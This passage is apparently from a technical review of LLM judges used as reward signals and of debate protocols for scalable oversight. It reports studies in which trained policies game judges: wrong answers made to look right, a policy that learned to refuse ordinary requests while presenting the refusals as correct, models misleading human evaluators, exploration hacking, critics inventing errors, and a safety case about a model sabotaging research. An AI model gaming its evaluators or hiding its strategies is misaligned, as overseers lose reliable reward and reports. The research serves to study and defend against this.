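A judge that is right on 80% of the first kind of pair and 60% of the second has a length bias of 0.20. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead measures bias by adding harmless padding to an answer, and reports 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, which compares judges with people, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. People may favour length too much themselves, so a judge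 can match them and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* puts the bias below 0.011 for all its judges and recommends that researchers give it less attention. The padding test is the most relevant of these to training, since a policy can easily learn to add padding.

A modest bias in a judge can matter more in training than on a benchmark. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that judges of answers about images tend to choose the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. They scored above 65% on a benchmark where informativeness was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell almost to chance. A judge's benchmark score thus depends on how often the feature it favors accompanies the better answer. A policy in training can lower that frequency by adding the feature to its answers without making them better.

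A judge may give a wrong verdict because it is biased or because it can't tell which answer is better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates these causes by measuring its 12 types of bias only on judgments that were initially correct.

### Wrong answers that look right

The main fault of a judge that reads one answer at a time is that it accepts wrong answers. It can't have position bias, because it doesn't compare answers. Zhou (2026) measured how often such a judge accepts wrong answers in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Before any training, Qwen3-4B judged its own answers without seeing the reference answers. It accepted 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones.

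Qwen3-1.7B also accepted 45% of its own programs that failed their tests, and the larger Qwen3-8B accepted 26% of them. Neither judge ran the code. Zhou's explanation is that without a reference, the judge sees only whether an answer looks correct, and that for much reasoning it is easier to recognise a plausible solution than to verify one.

Examples in the judge's prompt can add to the problem. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held a set of answers fixed and varied only how many of the example verdicts in the prompt were "yes". A surplus of "yes" examples raised the answers' measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, to far above the human consensus. A surplus of "no" examples left the judge close to that consensus. Because the standard here is human opinion, the figures show that the judge departed from that opinion, and the rise in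 false positives is an inference.

### The judge's own answers

Earlier studies found that judges prefer their own writing, but those studies mostly used tasks such as summarising, where the judge's answer might have been better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers, taken from MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). It tested 11 judges with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answer with one from each of seven other models, in both orders and without being told which model wrote which answer.

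The measure that matters most for training covers only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

$$HSPP = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge still prefers its own answer}}{\text{all pairs in which its own answer is wrong and the other is right}}$$

Chen and colleagues call this the harmful self-preference propensity. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best solver among the judges, it was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Yet when that model preferred its own answer on MATH500 and exactly one of the two answers was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. The two MATH500 figures can both hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, if its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, it might pick its own answer in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4. It would then be correct in 96 of the 99 pairs where it picked its own answer, or 97%, but would reject only one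 of its four wrong answers.

The judge's preference for its own style could explain the 86% rate, but so could repeated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem is likely to make it again while checking, whoever wrote the answer. The experiment cannot separate these causes because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. Reasoning before the verdict lowered the rate in every model tested on MATH500 and MMLU, which fits the repeated-mistake explanation, since reasoning gives the judge another chance to find the mistake.

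Chen and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were better at judging answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found only a weak correlation across 11 models and 21 tasks, mainly because verdicts depended so much on the particular answer being judged. Both findings may be right, because Chen and colleagues compared models of very different ability on the same task, whereas Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions. A model that can solve a question may still accept someone else's wrong answer to it.

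Taking the judge from another family of models is an unreliable guard against shared errors. Zhou found that Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76%. Judges from different companies also err on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers on RewardBench, compared with 0.40 between Gemini judges. Six of these leading judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight judges, so a mixed panel provided more evidence, although the experiment does not identify why.

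### What happens when a policy trains against the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard description of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model as the true standard and trained policies against another that only approximated it. As training went on, the approximate score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, and it was less severe with larger reward models. It can also happen with human evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it.

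*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the "gold-standard" judge and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

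The judges that scored immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies ended with the highest possible score from their own judge while their gold-standard score fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold-standard judge prevented it.

Fixed tests did not show in advance that policies would hack a judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, but policies trained against it still hacked it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, but the policies trained against it kept improving by the gold standard's scores.

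The results looked like a success until the researchers read the outputs. In the best-known case, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misrepresented it as the correct response, which it did in all 100 outputs they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against them. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. It preferred the policy to a Gemini model about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above several leading models.

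The gold standard was itself a judge, and the policy had found errors that it shared with the smaller judge. The smaller judge was trained on the gold standard's written reasoning and probably learned some of its blind spots from it. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the gold standard's scores for the resulting policies fell in the usual way. A curve that shows no overoptimisation is therefore weak evidence that none occurred when a second language model supplies the true score.

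### More convincing, not more correct

Mathematics problems have answer keys, which remove that doubt. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning when it answered, which cut its accuracy to about 20% and left many wrong answers that training could exploit.

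After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while accuracy slipped from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, then

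$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,FPR - a\,FNR$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Before training this gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.51$. Training pushed the false positive rate to about 0.91 and the difference to about 0.74. It can never exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% and the difference only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, though. A small difference can mean that the policy makes few errors, and says little about how carefully the judge checks them.

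Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

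The policy had learned to make errors that deceive judges in general. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average than before, with tidy working and wrong arithmetic. Requiring three judges to agree did not help, even when their agreement was the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

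Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than changing the judge. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject it if unsure, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's solution still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The model could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing an answer made it more likely to agree. Zhou also trained a policy with a stricter procedure, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

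Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the final answer is short enough to match exactly. It therefore helps least when the judge is weak at the task. On harder programming tasks, it made the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, worse because most of that judge's solutions were wrong.

Zhou's main result also depends on deliberately preventing the policy from reasoning. Hacking did not always occur, either. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance became inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

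### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy and the judge were the same model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate models so that each could be varied independently. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems after brief supervised training. They were paired with eight frozen judges from four model families in 12 combinations, or "cells", with two to four training runs in each. Given a problem and a solution, the judge answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, with no written reasoning. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "Yes". Training used group relative policy optimisation with no KL penalty.

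Judges start with different false positive rates, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error each policy came to exploit. For each cell he set an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. If $FPR_0$ is the false positive rate at that point and $FPR$ the rate later on, the *fooled fraction* is

$$h = \frac{FPR - FPR_0}{1 - FPR_0}$$

The measure $h$ is 0 if the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the false positive rate rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so $h = 0.595/0.735 \approx 0.81$.

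In the table, AUC is the chance that the judge initially scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Acceptance and accuracy are measured on the held-out problems at the start and at step 150. Onset is the typical step at which $h$ first reaches and holds 0.3, and plateau is the average $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Acceptance | Accuracy | Onset | Plateau |
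|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 49.4 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
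| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 23.0 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 12.9 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 17.2 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not logged | 0.61 → 0.47 | 18.0 | 0.98 |

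Acceptance rose in all 11 cells where Wang recorded it, from 0.57 to 0.91 in one of them. But mean accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any cell during training, and it fell sharply under the weakest judges.

Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything. Wang tested this by using the same recipe to reward answers that matched the answer key. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' rewards were the reason that policy had not improved. The 0.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, which could be chance. The rise from 0.57 to 0.91 occurred with the 0.5B policy, so the lack of improvement in that run is not clear evidence against the judge. The fall in accuracy under weaker judges is harder to attribute to the recipe, because training on the answer key caused no such fall.

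Most of the answers that earned undeserved rewards contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly found 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the study, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In every cell except the one with Qwen3-0.6B, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so greater length does not explain why it accepted them.

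Both policies were Qwen2.5 models, yet the Qwen2.5 judge was the hardest to fool among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its plateau with the 0.5B policy was 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. This doesn't rule out the concern that a judge shares errors with a policy from its own family, because Qwen2.5-7B also began with the best AUC of the three, which may have outweighed any shared errors.

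### The gap between policy and judge, or the judge itself

Two explanations of how fast hacking develops lead to different advice. In the gap account, the speed depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy. Kenton and colleagues take this view. They used a judge weaker than the policy in their experiment, and they argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is the weaker of the two. If so, a frozen judge would become less safe as the policy improves. In the judge account, the speed depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a developer could rely on a good judge for longer.

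Most evidence fits both. If a researcher swaps in a smaller judge and hacking speeds up, the judge has become worse and has also fallen further behind the policy. Wang therefore looked for cells in which the two accounts disagree, measuring the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{AUC}{1-AUC} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the policy's initial accuracy. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead. The 0.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-3B judge has a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge has a gap of 1.49. The gap account predicts that hacking should start no earlier in the first cell. It started much earlier, after 17 steps instead of 45, and with the threshold of $h = 0.5$ that Wang had chosen in advance it started 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of cells pointed the same way.

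This is evidence against the simplest form of the gap account, but 12 cells are too few to be conclusive. Across all of them, the plateau had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, which favours the judge account. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and the difference for onset is just as uncertain. Because there are only two policies, the gap is a transformed AUC minus one of two constants, so the gap and the AUC vary together in most of the data. The cells also share policies and judges, so even these wide intervals are too narrow.

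A judge's AUC also depends on the policy whose answers it labels. Each judge that Wang tested on both policies had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers; for Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.844 to 0.808. A judge's "own quality" therefore already includes some of the effect that the gap account describes.

The experiment also barely tests the situation the gap account describes. In 11 cells the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception, Qwen3-0.6B, had fewer parameters than its policy but solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). It started accepting wrong answers no sooner than the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge did, and both plateaus were too close to 1 to have gone much higher. A judge much less capable than the policy might behave quite differently.

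The study also calls for caution because it is a single-author preprint on one task with very small policies, and Wang added several of the comparisons after seeing some results. He discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 carried out all the computations and prepared the manuscript under his direction. An audit of 300 answers that had been automatically marked wrong found that 17 were right, 12 of them from the 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. Correcting for these marking errors slightly lowers the plateau for that policy and judge and strengthens Wang's main comparison.

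Zhou's results offer some independent support for the judge account. After training, Qwen3-4B accepted 89% of wrong answers when it only scored them and none when it solved the problem first, although the policy and the judge were the same models in both cases. Someone who favours the gap account could reply that solving first makes the judge more capable in practice, and so widens its lead over the policy. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to train policies of many different abilities, each against judges well above and well below its own level.

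## How a debate produces a reward label

Debate gives the same judge more to read before it reaches a verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too hard for a human judge to answer alone. Later researchers replaced the human judge with a language model and changed who speaks, how often, and which side they take.

### The original game

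In the original version, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and training raises each model's chance of winning. After training, developers can use a model's answer without running a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and prices. A debater that fails to answer a decisive objection loses, even if all its other points hold up, so a debate can be much shorter than a full list of arguments.

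The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' paper, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and honesty is the best strategy. They say the claim has to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, so it matters that debaters commit to an answer first. However, neither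 player could lie about a pixel, and the judge's difficulty was that it saw too little of the image. A judge of mathematical solutions can see the whole solution but may not understand it.

### Who speaks and who chooses the side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares several protocols on questions with two possible answers. In *assigned-side debate*, the experimenter gives each debater one of the answers to defend. The debaters speak for three rounds by default, either simultaneously or in turn, and then the judge picks an answer. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate.

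Two variants let a model choose its side. In *open consultancy*, which the same study credits to Roger (2024), the consultant argues for the answer it picks as correct. In *open debate*, one debater picks its answer the same way, and the other must defend the opposite answer. These variants are closer to training, where the judge labels answers that the policy has chosen.

In the *proposer-critic debate* that Elasky and colleagues study, the proposer writes its own answer instead of starting from ready-made options, and the critic agrees or disagrees with it. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither can switch sides. The judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. A shorter version, *openings-only debate*, ends with the critic's initial position. If the critic is also removed, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, which is single-judge labelling.

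For their training experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used a *solution-critique* format. The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds to it, and the judge decides whether the proposer wins. In a longer version, the proposer can write a rebuttal before the judge decides. Both players reason first, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but solutions have no limit.

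| Protocol | Who argues | Who chooses the side | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-judge labelling | Nobody | – | Whether the answer is right, or which of two is better |
| Consultancy | One consultant | Experimenter | Which of two answers is right |
| Open consultancy | One consultant | Consultant | Whether the consultant's answer is right |
| Assigned-side debate | Two debaters | Experimenter | Which of two answers is right |
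| Open debate | Two debaters | One debater; the other must oppose it | Which of two answers is right |
| Proposer-critic debate | Proposer and critic | Each chooses its own | Whether the proposer's answer is right |
| Solution-critique | Proposer, then critic | Proposer chooses the answer; the reward favours a critic that opposes it | Whether the proposer's final answer is right |
| Solution-critique with rebuttal | Proposer, critic, proposer | As above | As above |

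The order of speeches can favour one side, since nobody can answer the last speech. The critic speaks last in the shorter solution-critique format, and the proposer speaks last in the longer one. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including simultaneous speeches, a second debate with the order reversed, and a points bonus like the one the second player gets in Go.

The usefulness of a critique also depends on what the judge has to decide. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the verdict depends only on the final answer. A critic may prove that one step is wrong, but the final number could still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, because finding one error is much easier than working out the correct answer.

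### From the verdict to the reward

Kenton and colleagues sample the judge's verdict eight times for each debate. If $r$ is the share of votes for the proposer, then

$$\text{proposer's reward} = r \qquad \text{critic's reward} = 1 - r$$

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends. The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game *constant-sum*. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy. In addition to these rewards, players receive penalties for exceeding the word limit or breaking the required format.

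Opposing rewards are meant to stop the players from colluding. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, and the debaters could learn to tell consistent lies. The same problem could arise in proposer-critic debate if developers rewarded the critic for agreeing with an answer that the judge accepts, because both players would gain by endorsing a wrong answer that the judge believed. The constant-sum rule removes this incentive, but the critic gains equally whether the judge rejects a right answer or a wrong one.

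In the Google DeepMind experiment, one model plays both proposer and critic. During training, the researchers pick one turn of a debate at random, keep everything before it fixed, and sample several versions of that turn. These are either solutions to the same question, which train the model as proposer, or critiques of the same solution, which train it as critic. Each version is compared with the others sampled for that turn.

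An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the policy sometimes gives a plain, correct answer to a question and sometimes a persuasive, wrong one.

| | Judge alone | Judge with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the plain right answer | 55% | 50% |
| Accepts the persuasive wrong answer | 60% | 30% |
| Average reward for right minus average reward for wrong | −0.05 | +0.20 |

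Without the critic, the wrong answer gets a higher average reward than the right one, so training makes it more common. With the critic, the right answer gets the higher average reward, even though the judge becomes slightly less likely to accept it. The critic lowers the average reward for both answers, but this does no harm in itself because training raises the probability of whichever answer to the same question scores higher.

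This reward difference equals the quantity $J$ in Rad and colleagues' model, which must be above zero for the policy to improve. A critic that lowered both acceptance rates by 30 percentage points would halve the judge's false positives but leave the difference at −0.05. A critic helps training only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than for right ones.

With eight independent votes, an answer's reward typically varies by about 0.17 around its average, so it takes many more comparisons to detect a difference of 0.05 than a difference of 0.20.

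When every answer to a question is wrong, training favours the answer whose error the critic is least able to demonstrate. There may also be errors that no critic can find.

### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues support their central claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge answers a question $q$ alone, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and the judge only checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP. The judge accepts when

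$$\exists x \; H(q, x) = 1$$

which means that some answer exists that passes the check. This corresponds to training a policy with a single judge. Adding a critic, who responds with $y$, gives

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

so the proposer now needs an answer that passes whatever the critic says. Each further speech adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

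Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can save the judge work. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range. It might give 41,538 for the lower half, which is correct, and 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the debater must then split that half. A false total always leaves at least one false part, so after about 20 splits the dispute is over a single number. The judge only has to check that the parts add up to the total at each split and that the debater is right about whether the last number is prime.

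The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge checks without error. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy and do not expect real training to reach such play. They worry that training could cycle, with both models becoming honest and getting worse at exposing lies, until a model that starts lying again can win. The halving method also fails for processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose a series of random outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together.

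### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can make a lie easier to tell than to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example it credits to Barnes (2020). A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

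The opponent can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to show which one, it must find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for such numbers. If it challenges a true claim instead, it loses the debate. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains an error neither side can feasibly locate. Barnes found that such arguments arose in experiments with people, though nobody had set out to design them.

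In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the proposer write out every step of its argument. The opponent then names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find the error by working through the argument, with computation that grows only slightly faster than the argument's length, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person could train a model to write long contracts by checking a few sentences of each.

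People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose a model reviewing the research on caffeine and learning excludes a study because of a flaw in its method. The model has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the judge asks several people, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If small changes in such judgements can change the conclusion by up to $K$ times as much, the number of people needed grows with $K^2$.

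Doubly-efficient debate works only where someone could write a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. A powerful model might reach a correct conclusion that has no such argument. The proofs allow for disagreement between people, but they don't cover questions on which most people are wrong. The researchers leave how to handle those questions as an open problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

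The 2025 protocol again breaks an argument into parts, but doesn't require the proposer to write everything out. The proposer, now called the *prover*, divides its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

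The estimator does not have to find the error in an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator rejects the argument as a whole but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is zero because it can't locate the error either.

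Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. A dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average against a suitable estimator, which needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims only slightly affect its conclusion. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's probability of changing must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number.

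For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has $\rho = 10$. If the prover can't find a stable argument for its answer, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is right. This protects against false positives.

Both results have practical limits. The honest prover's guaranteed average gain is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the argument is divided after the first division. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the gain is only 1/256, which noise in training could easily hide. Each additional subclaim per level multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight, so an argument can have only a few subclaims at each level. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made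 the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects the error. A later section covers an experimental test of the protocol.

### What a safety case needs besides accurate labels

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger they consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts:

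1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Accurate labels mainly support the second part. For the first, developers also need evidence that the model is not *exploration hacking*, or avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. A critic might never try a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test holds the proposer fixed and keeps training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. Buhl and colleagues say that no reliable method exists yet.

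The second part also requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and a judge without large systematic errors. Even a perfect judge of individual steps could fail to notice that a debater uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims. *Cross-examination*, which questions copies of the debater independently, can expose this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

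To keep the error rate low while the model is in use, the company would continue debate training on the model's real work. To limit the damage from the remaining errors, the company would run the model in a data centre with no outside connection and reset it after perhaps 12 hours. The company would use the model's final report only if several separate debates all concluded that it was accurate. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments test a narrower prerequisite: whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels at all.

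### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the proposer's answer, so training can teach it to make up errors as well as find them. Suppose the critic in the invented example persuades the judge to reject most right answers, so that the judge accepts the plain right answer only 20% of the time but still accepts the wrong one 30% of the time. The reward difference is then −0.10, which is worse than with no critic. Kenton and colleagues limit the length of critiques because they think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

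Irving and colleagues accept that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Their answer is that the opponent is equally capable and has an incentive to expose any deception. How well this works depends on whether the opponent gets to reply. In the shorter solution-critique format, the proposer can't respond to the critique. The formula for this format, $\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$, requires an answer that the judge accepts after every possible critique, including the most misleading one. A rebuttal $z$ relaxes this requirement:

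$$\exists x \, \forall y \, \exists z \; H(q, x, y, z) = 1$$

A critique can now mislead the judge for a while, as long as some reply from the proposer would change the judge's mind back. In practice, this protects right answers only if the proposer can find that reply with its computing power and the judge recognises that the reply is correct.

The later protocols meet these conditions by narrowing the dispute. In doubly-efficient debate, a false objection to a sound step fails because the judge checks that step. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument wins even against an estimator with unlimited computing power, because the final human judgement is weighted most heavily. Both guarantees fail if the judge is consistently wrong about the small question it decides.

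The solution-critique format does not narrow the dispute in this way. A weak AI judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the final answer is right. If long or confident critiques sway the judge, the theory does not guarantee that it will accept a correct answer. A word limit makes such persuasion harder, but it also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

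## Does debate help a judge answer questions? Studies from 2022 to 2026

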